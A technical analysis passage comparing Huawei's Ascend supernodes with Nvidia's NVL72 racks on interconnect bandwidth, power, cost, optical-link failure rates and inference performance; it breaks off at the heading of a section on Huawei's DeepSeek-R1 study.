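A sum of link speeds also does not show how many chips can work closely together. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey with two co-authors at Huawei, defines the effective size of a scale-up network as the number of accelerators over which it can sustain the bandwidth and delay that the work needs. By that definition, the size of an Atlas 950 built like UB-Mesh depends on the work. It could be 8,192 chips for work that needs 0.1 terabytes a second per chip, but a rack or less for work that needs 1 terabyte a second.

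### The Atlas 960E and its optical engines

David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, launched the Atlas 960E in September 2026. It would match the computing speed announced for the Atlas 950 with half as many chips. 董 reports that air-cooled Ascend 960 supernodes will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the fourth. The Atlas 960E is liquid-cooled, so it should go on sale in the fourth quarter.

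Its main new feature is the Hi-ONE optical engine, which sits a few centimetres from the chip it serves and uses linear drive, like the modules in the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei says 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 plug-in modules of 800 gigabits a second each, which would save more than 550 kilowatts. Each engine carries 7.2 terabits a second, as much as nine modules, so 5,500 engines have the capacity of 49,500 modules. That is closer to Huawei's figure than to the 40,000 modules TechNode reports.

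Huawei may not have used the 7.2-terabit engine widely yet. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* reports a plan to deploy a first generation of 3.2 terabits during 2026. In May 2026 the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry standards group, started work on a proposal from Huawei and others for a 12.8-terabit successor module, according to LiveNews.co.nz.

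Huawei did not publish a total link bandwidth for the Atlas 960E, but it can be estimated from the number of optical engines. With electronic switches, every optical link needs one engine at the chips' end and another at the switches' end. The 5,500 engines would then give each chip about 1.2 terabytes a second over fibre, counting both directions. If each chip has a total bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second, the rest would have to stay on copper, and the machine would not be non-blocking.

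Optical circuit switches would change the result because they steer light without turning it into an electrical signal, so they need no engines. 陶 says the July Atlas 950 uses them between cabinets. If so, all 5,500 engines could serve the chips directly, giving each chip about 2.4 terabytes a second, enough for all the traffic of a chip that runs at 2 terabytes a second. The bandwidth between two groups of chips would then depend on how the operator sets the switches.

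Huawei now describes its short links as copper and its long ones as optical. A year earlier, Xu had said that "all-optical interconnect" would link all of the Atlas 950's cabinets. The two descriptions are compatible if Xu meant only the links between cabinets. 陶's account of the July machine supports this reading, with electrical links inside each cabinet and fibre between them. Xu's phrase is still easy to misread, because most of the Atlas 950's bandwidth runs over copper if the machine follows UB-Mesh.

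### Huawei's comparison with Nvidia's rack

Xu claimed in September 2025 that the Atlas 950 would have 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of the rack now called the Vera Rubin NVL72. He must have used Nvidia's announced figure of 260 terabytes a second, because the Atlas 950's 16.3 petabytes a second divided by that figure is 62.7. The claim compares whole machines, so counting Nvidia's dies as chips did not affect it.

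At Nvidia's revised figure of 216 terabytes a second, the ratio rises to 75. Other ways of comparing the machines give very different results.

| Comparison | Atlas 950 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, as Xu compared them | 16.3 PB/s | 260 TB/s | 62 |
| Aggregate, with Nvidia's current figure | 16.3 PB/s | 216 TB/s | 75 |
| Aggregate of the 1,024-chip machine | 2 PB/s | 216 TB/s | 9.5 |
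| Bisection, if built like UB-Mesh | 0.46 to 1.8 PB/s | 108 TB/s | 4 to 17 |
| Per chip | 2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 0.67 |
| Per cabinet | 102 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 0.47 |

Most of the 62-fold advantage comes from comparing 160 cabinets with one rack. Nvidia's rack has more link bandwidth per chip and about twice as much per cabinet. In total, 160 Nvidia racks would have more scale-up bandwidth, but it would be split into 160 separate domains.

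Huawei's SuperPoDs have far more link bandwidth for their computing speed than Nvidia's racks. Xu put the full Atlas 950 at 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack, and with Nvidia's current FP8 figure the ratio is about 6.5. The 1,024-chip version has about a fifth less FP8 speed than a Vera Rubin rack, but more than nine times the aggregate link bandwidth. It would therefore count as much larger than the Nvidia rack under a limit on aggregate bandwidth, but slightly smaller under a limit on computing speed.

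## Power and cost

A CloudMatrix 384 uses about four times as much power as a GB200 NVL72 and has less than twice its BF16 speed. Most of the gap comes from Huawei's older chips. The optical modules probably use only about a twentieth of the CloudMatrix's power, though they are the most visible difference between the two machines.

### How much power the 2025 machines use

Patel and colleagues estimate that the CloudMatrix 384 uses 4.1 times the power of the NVL72 and 2.5 times the power per unit of BF16 speed. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same SemiAnalysis work, lists 559 kilowatts for Huawei's machine and 145 for Nvidia's, which is 3.9 times the power and 2.3 times the power per unit of speed. Both use speeds of 300 and 180 petaflops, so they differ only on power. If Nvidia's rack uses 145 kilowatts, the higher ratio implies about 595 for the CloudMatrix. These are all outside estimates,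 for which a 6 percent difference is small. The calculations below use 559 and 145 kilowatts.

The power gap is smaller by other measures. Huawei's machine has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's, so it uses only 1.1 times as much power per terabyte of memory. It uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and about 1.9 times as much per unit of scale-up bandwidth, of which it has 269 terabytes a second. The relevant measure depends on the work. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes arithmetic speed as the limit when a model reads a prompt and memory bandwidth as the limit when it generates the answer. Huawei's power disadvantage should therefore be smaller for generating answers than for reading prompts.

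### The optics' share

Chu and colleagues give 16 to 17 watts for an 800-gigabit module with a DSP, so a 400-gigabit one should use about 8. The DSP accounts for about half of a module's power, and Huawei's linear modules don't have one, so they should use about 4 watts each.

Huawei's supernode has an estimated 5,376 optical modules in its scale-up network and 6,912 in total, including the scale-out network. The machine delivers 300 petaflops and uses 559 kilowatts. At Nvidia's 0.81 kilowatts per petaflop, the same performance would take 242 kilowatts, or 317 fewer.

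| Modules counted | Power of the modules | Share of the 559 kW | Size relative to the 317 kW excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,376 linear (scale-up only) | 22 kW | 4% | 7% |
| 6,912 linear (all) | 29 kW | 5% | 9% |
| 5,376 with DSPs | 44 kW | 8% | 14% |
| 6,912 with DSPs | 57 kW | 10% | 18% |

The first row fits Huawei's design best, because Nvidia's racks also need optical modules for scale-out. The table leaves out the SerDes in the chips at each end, which have more work to do when the modules are linear. At the 13 picojoules per bit that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for the whole link, the power comes to 28 kilowatts, still only 5 percent of the total.

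Even if Huawei's scale-up modules used no power, its machine would need 2.2 times as much power per petaflop as Nvidia's, instead of 2.3. Dividing each machine's power equally among its accelerators gives 1.5 kilowatts per Ascend 910C and 2.0 per Blackwell. Huawei's chip thus uses nearly three-quarters as much power for less than a third of the BF16 speed. Its 7-nanometre circuits need more energy per operation than Nvidia's 4-nanometre ones.

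The switches could account for more of the excess power than the modules. The power use of Huawei's 448 switch chips is unclear, but at 200 watts each they would use 90 kilowatts, or 28 percent of the excess. Huawei needs so many partly because it links so many weak chips, so the older chips indirectly add to this power use, as does the network design. Roughly two-thirds of the excess would still come from the accelerators, their memory, the CPUs and everything else in the racks.

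Chu and colleagues found a similarly small role for optics in the scale-out network of a large cluster of Nvidia's eight-chip Rubin servers. Replacing plug-in modules with co-packaged optics would cut the optical parts' power by about 70 percent, but the cluster's total power by only about 1 percent.

### What optics would have added to Nvidia's rack

Nvidia's 20-kilowatt estimate comes from Jensen Huang's keynote at its GTC conference in March 2024. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes him as saying that "transceivers and retimers alone would have cost 20,000 watts". Retimers are chips that clean up a signal along its path. Ernest Chiang's transcript of the keynote has "2 kilowatts" at one point, but it also has 20,000 watts and, a few lines later, 20 kilowatts.

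The larger figure is right. It agrees with SemiAnalysis's 19.4 kilowatts, and the newer figure for 800-gigabit modules gives nearly the same result. The rack would need 1,296 of these modules, which would use 21 to 22 kilowatts at 16 to 17 watts each.

At 5 picojoules per bit, the copper links use about 5 kilowatts, so Huang exaggerated when he also said copper did the job "completely for free". But optical links would have needed SerDes circuits too, so 20 kilowatts is still a fair estimate of what Nvidia saved.

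Huang put the rack at 120 kilowatts, so the 20 kilowatts for optics would have raised its power by about a sixth. Huawei's scale-up modules add only about 4 percent to the power of the rest of its machine, because its linear modules use half as much power per bit and the machine has only about half as much scale-up bandwidth per kilowatt as Nvidia's. Optics would therefore have added proportionally more power for Nvidia, which has the more efficient chips. Nvidia could have halved the 20 kilowatts with linear modules, but the optics would still have used enough power to run about five accelerators per rack.

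### Vera Rubin and the Atlas 950

Nvidia gives 227 kilowatts as the design power of a Vera Rubin NVL72 at its highest setting. Engineers use this number to size the power supply and cooling, and Nvidia warns that it is not a prediction of what a rack draws in use. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues had expected 180 to 220 kilowatts, depending on whether the customer lets each accelerator use 1,800 or 2,300 watts. The higher setting adds about 20 percent to the rack's power but much less to its speed. At 2,300 watts, the accelerators take 166 kilowatts, or nearly three-quarters of the total. Linking this rack with optical modules at the current NVLink speed would have added about 36 kilowatts.

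Huawei gave no power figure when it announced the Atlas 950, according to TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD*. Huawei's product page now lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 accelerators. At that rate, the 16 cabinets of the 1,024-chip version would use about 1.6 megawatts, not counting any separate network cabinets.

The same page lists 1.68 terabytes a second of link bandwidth per chip, less than the 2 terabytes Xu announced, and 1.72 petabytes a second for 1,024 chips. The 1,024-chip total is eight times the Vera Rubin rack's, while Xu's figure implied at least nine times.

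| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950, 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 227 kW | 1,600 kW |
| Kind of figure | outside estimate | outside estimate | maker's design power | maker's figure, chip cabinets only |
| kW per petaflop, BF16 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| kW per petaflop, eight-bit | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| kW per TB/s of scale-up bandwidth | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

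Huawei has fallen further behind in computing speed per watt. In BF16, its 2025 machine needed 2.3 times as much power per petaflop as Nvidia's, and the Atlas 950 needs about four times as much as the Vera Rubin rack. In eight-bit formats, the ratio rose from about 2.4 to more than nine. Nvidia concentrated its improvements on the shorter formats, while Huawei's new chip runs at 0.49 petaflops in BF16, down from 0.78 for its old one.

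The Atlas figure may overstate the gap, because Huawei also describes the cabinet as having a 100-kilowatt power supply, and machines seldom draw all the power their supplies can deliver. Even at half that level, the Atlas 950 would need twice as much power per BF16 petaflop as Nvidia's rack.

Bandwidth is the exception, with the Atlas 950 using slightly less power than Nvidia's rack per terabyte a second of links. This measure favors chips that compute slowly but have fast links, and the bandwidth total probably includes many short copper links that data must cross more than once.

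### The Atlas 960E's 550 kilowatts

Huawei expects the Atlas 960E's optical engines to save 550 kilowatts, or about 11.5 watts for each of the 48,000 plug-in modules they replace. An 800-gigabit module with a DSP uses 15 to 17 watts, so the 48,000 modules would have used 720 to 816 kilowatts. The 5,500 engines would then use 170 to 266 kilowatts, or about 31 to 48 watts each, which is 4 to 7 picojoules per bit. This is plausible, although the low end would be below the published estimates for co-packaged engines.

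Huawei's engines could save 550 kilowatts only if the comparison is with modules that have DSPs. Linear modules like those in the CloudMatrix 384 would have used about 400 kilowatts in total, and replacing them with the engines would save perhaps 150 kilowatts.

Huawei has not said how much power the whole Atlas 960E will use. If it used as much per chip as the Atlas 950, including the rest of the cabinet, the total would be 6.4 megawatts, and 550 kilowatts would be about 9 percent of that. The Ascend 960 is a faster chip and may well use more power, which would make that percentage smaller.

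### Prices

The only public price for a CloudMatrix 384 is $8 million. TrendForce took the figure from Igor's Lab, a hardware site, which cited the Financial Times. It is unclear what the price includes.

Chu and colleagues estimate what Nvidia's racks cost a large cloud company in capital, rather than their list price. They put a Vera Rubin NVL72 at $3.28 per accelerator per hour over four years, or about $115,000 per accelerator and $8.3 million per rack. The estimate appears to include storage and the surrounding network, so the rack itself should cost less.

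| | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | $8.0 million | $8.3 million |
| Per accelerator | $21,000 | $115,000 |
| Per petaflop, BF16 | $27,000 | $29,000 |
| Per petaflop, eight-bit | $14,000 | $6,600 |
| Per TB/s of scale-up bandwidth | $30,000 | $38,000 |

By these figures, Huawei's machine costs about as much as Nvidia's per unit of BF16 speed and twice as much per unit of eight-bit speed. It is about a fifth cheaper per unit of bandwidth, but that advantage could disappear if the two prices covered the same equipment. The Rubin rack is also a year newer. Chu and colleagues estimate that it costs about 45 percent more per accelerator than the GB300 NVL72, the last Blackwell rack. This makes a GB300 rack about $5.7 million, or $32,000 per BF16 petaflop, slightly more per petaflop than Huawei's machine.

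Optical modules account for a larger share of the system's price than of its power use. Huang said in 2025 that each accelerator in a large cluster needs about six modules at $1,000 each, according to Fierce Network. At that price, Huawei's 5,376 scale-up modules would cost $5.4 million, which is implausible for a machine that sells for $8 million. SemiAnalysis's price of $850 for a 1.6-terabit module is a better guide. At the same price per gigabit, a 400-gigabit module would cost about $210, and all the scale-up modules would cost $1.1 million, or 14 percent of the system's price. Electricity for them would cost about $44,000 over four years at $56 per megawatt-hour, the lower of two Chinese prices that Tom's Hardware quotes.

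### Does the power matter in China?

Patel and colleagues think Huawei can accept an inefficient machine because China is short of advanced chips but not of electricity. They say China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has, mostly from coal, and that it leads the world in solar, wind and hydroelectric capacity.

At $56 per megawatt-hour, running a CloudMatrix 384 at full power costs about $274,000 a year. That is $155,000 more than a machine with Nvidia's efficiency would cost to run, a difference equal to 2 percent of the purchase price. At $90.70, the Chinese average for 2022, the difference would be $252,000. Cooling and other overheads would add to this, but probably not enough to change a buyer's mind.

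China's electricity supply is not a serious limit at this scale either, because Huawei would run out of chips long before the country ran out of power. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had enough TSMC dies for 1.05 million Ascend 910C chips. In CloudMatrix systems, those chips would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of one or two large nuclear reactors.

The calculation is different for an operator with a fixed supply of power. A 100-megawatt site could run about 690 GB200 racks, with 124 exaflops in BF16, or 179 CloudMatrix systems, with 54 exaflops. For each kilowatt wasted, the operator loses computing worth far more than the electricity. This is why 20 kilowatts per rack mattered to Nvidia, whose customers are often in this position. But Chinese companies could not legally buy the GB200, as Tom's Hardware notes, so their alternative to an inefficient machine was often less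 computing.

Floor space is a stronger objection to Huawei's supernodes than the electricity bill. The CloudMatrix 384 needs 16 racks for 300 petaflops, while Nvidia fits 180 petaflops into one. The full Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, compared the Atlas's 16 exaflops in FP4 with 18 exaflops in five Nvidia racks. The Nvidia figure assumes sparsity, and by the dense figure Nvidia would need six or seven racks. Huawei would still need more than 20 times as many cabinets, although Nvidia's racks would be separate scale-up domains and would need more space for their scale-out network.

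Spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool. The CloudMatrix averages only 35 kilowatts per rack, while an NVL72 draws 120 or more, which many data centres could not handle. The CloudMatrix produces four times as much heat in total, however, and Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* says its high power use makes cooling harder. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, the Atlas 950 gives up most of the advantage of spreading out and needs liquid cooling. For older buildings, Huawei also offers the Atlas 850E, an air-cooled supernode of up to 96 chips that fits in standard racks, according to 陶.

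Power also matters more as clusters grow. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would join 64 full supernodes. At 100 kilowatts per chip cabinet, it would draw about 820 megawatts, before cooling and the network cabinets. Tom's Hardware estimates the cluster's floor space at 64,000 square metres, about nine football pitches, not counting power rooms and cooling plant. Even a grid with plenty of total capacity may struggle to deliver that much power to one site.

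Huawei now competes on efficiency. In September 2026 it promoted "tokens per watt" as a measure for data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Tokens per watt*) and launched equipment that lets a data centre help stabilise the grid. That month it also advertised that the Atlas 960E's optics save 550 kilowatts. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the saving would be worth about $270,000 a year for each supernode.

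## Link failures and how each design survives them

Huawei's machines contain thousands of optical links, which fail more often than copper ones. Huawei adds spare lanes, modules and chips so that most faults do little harm. Nvidia's racks use copper links, but the switch chips and power supplies around them still fail.

### How an optical link fails

An optical module can fail permanently or drop out briefly. Its laser dims with age until the receiver can no longer distinguish the signal levels. Kohli and Teissier assume that the laser accounts for about 40 percent of failures in the links they study.

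Dirt can also cause link failures, because a speck of dust can block much of the light entering a fibre. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that dust from a construction site can cause bit errors, drop-outs or a link that never connects. Inside a plug-in module, light also crosses a small open gap, where a drifting particle can briefly interrupt it.

Engineers call a link that drops and comes back a flap. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites 5,000 to 60,000 flap incidents a day in production AI clusters, but the rate per link can't be calculated without cluster sizes. Faults between switches and network cards take about 161 minutes to locate on average.

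### How a copper rack fails

Copper links have no lasers and no light path to get dirty. *SHIFT* (2025) and Microsoft's *Mosaic* describe copper as more reliable than optical links, though Microsoft's team was promoting a replacement for both.

A copper rack's weak points are mostly mechanical. Each of the 5,184 wire pairs in a GB200 NVL72 passes through connectors, and a bent pin or a badly seated tray can break a lane. A damaged cable cartridge can affect many accelerators at once, and swapping a tray will not fix it. A coolant leak can force technicians to shut down a tray or the whole rack.

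In Nvidia's racks, the switch chips seem to cause more faults than the copper cables. The American AI company Reflection trained a model on GB300 NVL72 racks, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most NVLink faults to failed switch chips. The report's list of failure modes includes power, network cards, memory and storage, but not the cable spine or the cooling.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, reports that six of the ten hardware failures it analysed involved NVLink errors. Four of the six produced the error code that Reflection saw when switch chips failed. One server failed twice in a day, each time less than an hour into a training session, so restarting a job on the same hardware does not always help.

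### Why one failed link can stop thousands of chips

In large training jobs, no chip can continue until all of them have combined their corrections to the model. If one chip's data are missing, the other chips in its group wait, and then so do the other groups those chips belong to. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes how this spreading delay hides the origin of a fault, so engineers may need hours or days to find the bad machine.

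*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a test in which the team switched off a network port for 15 seconds during a transfer. Traffic stopped for about 10 seconds while the hardware retried, and then the team's software moved it to a spare port. With Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, the job hung once the retries ran out. Reflection had a similar problem with an older version of NCCL, in which a bug hid network card failures and left jobs stalled until a timer ended them.

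A training job that survives a link failure can still slow down. In *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), OpenAI describes a training run on 50,000 accelerators in which one optical module on a switch flapped for about a minute. The fault affected only three of the job's servers, but the whole job ran about 25 percent slower until the links came back.

A supernode chip can also lock up when it reads distant memory, because it waits for the data as if the memory were its own, and the data may not arrive. According to slides that Liao and colleagues presented in August 2025, an optical drop-out of more than 100 milliseconds can crash a chip. They report 3.9 drop-outs a day in a supernode of 512 chips. If the rate grows in proportion to the number of chips, a supernode of 8,192 would have 62 a day, or one every 23 minutes. The slides do not show how many last longer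 than 100 milliseconds.

### The failure arithmetic

If modules fail independently, the average time between failures in a machine is

8,760 hours ÷ (number of modules × yearly failure rate).

The best published failure rates come from China. Huawei's *What Is Optical Module Channel Loss Resistance?* gives up to 0.4 percent a year for ordinary modules. Alibaba's field data, as cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), show that 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, or about 0.68 percent a year. An optical link has a module at each end, so the rate per module is at most about 0.34 percent a year. The two figures are close, but Huawei was advertising a remedy, and both describe scale-out networks. A rate of 1 percent a year is a cautious allowance for hotter or older modules.

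The table applies these rates to the 6,912 modules in a CloudMatrix 384, counting those in its scale-out network, and to the 48,000 modules that Huawei says the Atlas 960E would have needed without its new optical engines.

| Yearly failure rate per module | 6,912 modules | 48,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (from Alibaba's links) | one failure every 15 days | every 53 hours |
| 0.4% (Huawei, ordinary modules) | every 13 days | every 46 hours |
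| 1% (cautious case) | every 5 days | every 18 hours |

Downtime depends on the recovery time, which Huawei's *StarryLink Optical Module* gives as two hours on average. If 0.4 percent of modules failed each year and every failure stopped the machine, a CloudMatrix 384 would lose about 0.6 percent of its time, and a machine with 48,000 modules would lose more than 4 percent. Without protection, module failures would therefore be a minor problem at the size Huawei sells now but a serious one at the sizes it has announced.

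At the rate in Liao and colleagues' slides, a 384-chip supernode would have about three link drop-outs a day, or roughly 40 for every module that fails permanently. Surviving drop-outs therefore matters more than making modules last longer.

### Huawei's remedies

Huawei protects its links in layers, each of which handles a larger fault than the one before.

1. **Resend over the same link.** The sender keeps a copy of each packet until the next device confirms that it arrived intact. Ethernet now has a similar feature, link-layer retry. Opsasnick, in *Overview of UEC Link Layer Retry (LLR) and Credit-Based Flow Control (CBFC)*, explains that it recovers faster than resending over the whole route, but does not prevent losses from congestion.
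2. **Use another lane in the same module.** Huawei says about 90 percent of module failures affect a single lane. In its supernode design, a packet that fails on one lane goes out again on a backup lane.
3. **Use another module.** Each connection is spread across two modules, so a link keeps working if one of them dies.
4. **Use another route.** A chip in a CloudMatrix 384 can send through any of the seven groups of second-tier switches.
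5. **Replace the chip or the rack.** Each rack of 64 chips has one spare, and the supernode has a spare rack. If a rack fails, its work moves to the spare. The failed rack can then return as a weaker backup, using its own spare chip.

Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei's optical paths detect a fault and switch over on a scale of 100 nanoseconds, so the fault is invisible to software. On a long link, that can be only part of the recovery time, because light travels only about 20 metres through fibre in 100 nanoseconds. A fault signal from the far end of a 200-metre link would take at least a microsecond to reach the sender. Even a few microseconds is far below the 100 milliseconds that can crash a chip.

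OpenAI's experience supports the use of several routes. Its training network splits each network card's traffic across four or eight separate planes, and OpenAI leaves flapping links between switches in service because they hardly affect the job. During a run on 75,000 accelerators, operators had to reboot four switches, and in the case OpenAI describes in detail, the job slowed only briefly. But when the module on the network card flaps, the card loses all its planes at once and its connections fail. Huawei addresses this weakness by using two modules for each connection. However, OpenAI's network is scale-out, so the processor does not freeze while it waits for a packet.

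### The claims of 100 times and 99.8 percent

Xu also said that Huawei had made optical interconnect 100 times more reliable. He did not say what he was comparing it with, or whether he was counting dead modules, drop-outs or interrupted jobs.

In their slides, Liao and colleagues credit link-layer retry and the new module design with a hundredfold improvement. Applied to 3.9 drop-outs a day, that would leave one every 26 days in a 512-chip supernode. They also promise a hundredfold increase in the time between failures for the whole system, but the slides show it rising from one hour to one month, which would be about a 720-fold increase. ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB-Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) describes the system figure as a target.

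Spare lanes and second modules could plausibly cut the failures that affect software a hundredfold. If spare lanes mask the 90 percent of faults that affect only one lane, a tenth of the failures remain, which matches the 0.04 percent annual failure rate that Huawei claims for modules that can drop a bad lane. If a second module then masks nine-tenths of the rest, one failure in a hundred remains. This second step works only if the two modules seldom fail together, and technicians would still have to replace as many modules as before.

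Huawei later claimed, in its September 2026 announcement of the Atlas 960E, that the optical engines double the machine's fault-free operating time and give it 99.8 percent availability. The doubling is probably relative to the same machine with 48,000 plug-in modules. Huawei does not say how it got the availability figure or how it defines availability, such as whether all 4,096 chips must be working. The figure cannot come from the finished machine in use, because the chip was not due until 2027.

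Availability of 99.8 percent is a poor guide to how often the machine fails, because it also depends on how long each recovery takes. The machine would be down for 17.5 hours a year, which is one failure every 42 days if each recovery takes two hours, or one every three and a half days if each takes ten minutes.

The 960E has 5,500 engines, about a ninth of the number of modules they replace. If an engine fails as often as a module, optical failures would fall by almost 90 percent. Total failures would then halve, as the doubling implies, only if optics had caused a little over half of them. So either other parts cause many of the interruptions, or each engine fails more often than a module. A failed engine could also disable more of the machine than a failed module.

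### How the NVL72 performs in use

Reflection's run is the most detailed public record of NVL72 reliability. The company trained its model for 21.9 days on 6,144 accelerators, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times. Excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work, interruptions averaged one every 4.7 hours across the 96 racks, or one every 19 days per rack. The count includes software and storage faults, so the rate for hardware alone is lower.

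The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step. The job then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Over the whole run, 77 percent of the time went into training steps that Reflection kept. That share rose to 92 percent in the last 3.4 days, after the company adjusted its alerts, its fault detection and how often it saved its progress. Much of the lost time was therefore due to software and settings, even though the racks kept failing.

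Reflection uses only 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack for its main job, which takes 16 of the 18 compute trays. The other two trays, which hold 11 percent of the accelerators, run less important work and take over when a tray fails. Reflection also picks the 16 best-performing trays for the main job, and 64 is a convenient number for dividing up a model.

Reflection's repair system tries rebooting or power-cycling a bad tray, or hands it to the vendor. A repaired tray must pass a 2- to 2.5-hour test before it returns to service. If technicians swap a switch tray while a Vera Rubin rack is running, each accelerator loses a ninth of its links during the swap.

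Spare trays do not help when the whole rack loses power. Several power events made Reflection's entire fleet unusable, and in a later run of about four weeks on 10,500 accelerators, one fault took down several racks at once. Most of that run's accelerators generated text for training, and Reflection could repair them without restarting the whole job. Of the run's 99 recorded failures, 89 were resolved automatically.

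No operator appears to have published a comparable record for a Huawei supernode. The figure of 3.9 drop-outs a day comes from Huawei and is for a size of machine it does not sell. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems, so it must have much better data. At an annual failure rate of 0.4 percent, that fleet would lose about 20,000 scale-up modules a year.

### How much one failure takes away

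The table shows what each machine loses in a failure, assuming its software can keep using the parts that still work. The NVL72 column is for the Blackwell racks, which have 18 switch chips.

| Failed part | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| One cable link or optical module | 5.6% of one accelerator's bandwidth | 1.8% of one node's bandwidth to other nodes |
| One switch chip | 5.6% of every accelerator's bandwidth | first tier: 14% of the bandwidth of eight accelerators; second tier: 0.9% of every node's bandwidth to other nodes |
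| One compute tray or node | 4 of 72 accelerators | 8 of 384 accelerators |
| One rack | all 72 accelerators | 32 of 384 accelerators, or a quarter of the second-tier switches |

Most single faults remove a smaller share of bandwidth in Huawei's design than in Nvidia's, but Huawei's has far more parts that can fail. These losses are best cases. Reflection relied on NVLink errors to crash the affected process, which then triggered a repair, so a fault that removed a few percent of the bandwidth could still force a restart.

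A larger domain also makes better use of the chips that still work after a failure. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) describes two 32-chip domains, each with one failed chip, running jobs that need 16 chips apiece. Each domain has room for only one job, leaving a total of 30 working chips idle. A single 64-chip domain with the same two failures could run three jobs and leave 14 idle. Similarly, an NVL72 operator needs spares in every rack, while a supernode operator can share them among more chips. One spare node in a CloudMatrix 384 would take up 2 percent of the chips, compared with the 11 percent that Reflection sets aside.

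## What the networks deliver on real models

A faster network speeds up a model only to the extent that the chips were waiting for data. On Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, software has reached 28 to 84 percent of the published link speed, depending on the task. A large scale-up domain helps most when a mixture-of-experts model must generate answers quickly. That gain shrinks once the domain has enough chips to spread the experts across.

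### From bandwidth to time

The time a chip needs to send data is roughly

transfer time = data sent ÷ the chip's one-way bandwidth.

An Ascend 910C sends 392 gigabytes a second, so it takes 2.6 milliseconds to send 1 gigabyte, or 2.9 if only 200 of each link's 224 gigabits a second carry data. Nvidia's NVLink figures add both directions, so they have to be halved to get the speed in one direction. A Rubin chip sends 1,500 gigabytes a second and takes 0.7 milliseconds to send 1 gigabyte. Each transfer also has a fixed delay of a microsecond or two, which matters only for small messages.

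Rubin's advantage holds only while the data stay inside its rack. Suppose a model runs on 160 chips, and each chip sends 1 gigabyte, divided evenly among the other 159. In a CloudMatrix 384, all the data stay on the scale-up network. With 72-chip racks, a chip in a full rack has 88 of its 159 destinations in other racks, so 55 percent of its data must cross the slower scale-out network. The table applies the published speeds to this example.

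| Machine | One-way scale-up speed per chip | One-way scale-out speed per chip | 1 GB inside the domain | 1 GB spread over 160 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 392 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2.6 ms | 2.6 ms |
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 1.1 ms | 11 ms |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,500 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 0.7 ms | 2.5 ms |

Huawei's machine is four times as fast as the GB200 racks in this comparison, although each of its chips has less than half the scale-up bandwidth. The Vera Rubin racks match it because their scale-out links are 4.5 times as fast as the GB200's. With 384 chips instead of 160, the Rubin racks would need 3.6 milliseconds and be slower than Huawei's machine.

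Transfer time does not always slow the model down. If the chips alternate between computing and sending data, the two times add up. If software overlaps them, a step takes only as long as the slower of the two, so a faster network doesn't help once the transfer takes no longer than the computing.

### Why experts can use hundreds of chips

A model writes its answer one step at a time, and in each step the chips have to read the parameters from memory, which takes about as long for one user as for a hundred. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, and each die of an Ascend 910C reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, according to Hu and colleagues. If 32 dies share the model, each reads 21 gigabytes in 13 milliseconds. With 320 dies, each reads 2.1 gigabytes in 1.3 milliseconds. This simple estimate ignores duplicate copies of parameters and assumes that every expert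 handles at least one token in each step, which is nearly true with many users.

Spending 13 milliseconds on reading is tolerable if each user should get a token every 50 milliseconds, but it takes up nearly all the time if the target is 15. Spreading the experts more widely removes most of this reading time but adds network traffic. In Huawei's system, a die handles up to 96 tokens per step and sends each to eight experts. Zuo and colleagues give 7.5 kilobytes for each message to an expert and 14 kilobytes for the reply, which makes about 17 megabytes per layer. Over some 60 layers, each die sends about 1 gigabyte per step. This takes 5 milliseconds at the die's published link speed, and would take 40 milliseconds over one 400-gigabit link shared by the chip's two dies.

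Adding dies soon brings diminishing returns. Going from 32 dies to 320 saves 12 milliseconds per step, but going from 320 to 3,200 would save little more than 1. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in a layer, so a supernode with thousands of chips would mostly run more copies of it. A larger model could spread across more of the chips.

Chips reading a prompt, unlike those writing an answer, process thousands of tokens together in one pass through the parameters, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. Huawei therefore uses 160 chips for a group that writes answers but only 16 for one that reads prompts.

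### Huawei's DeepSeek-R1 study

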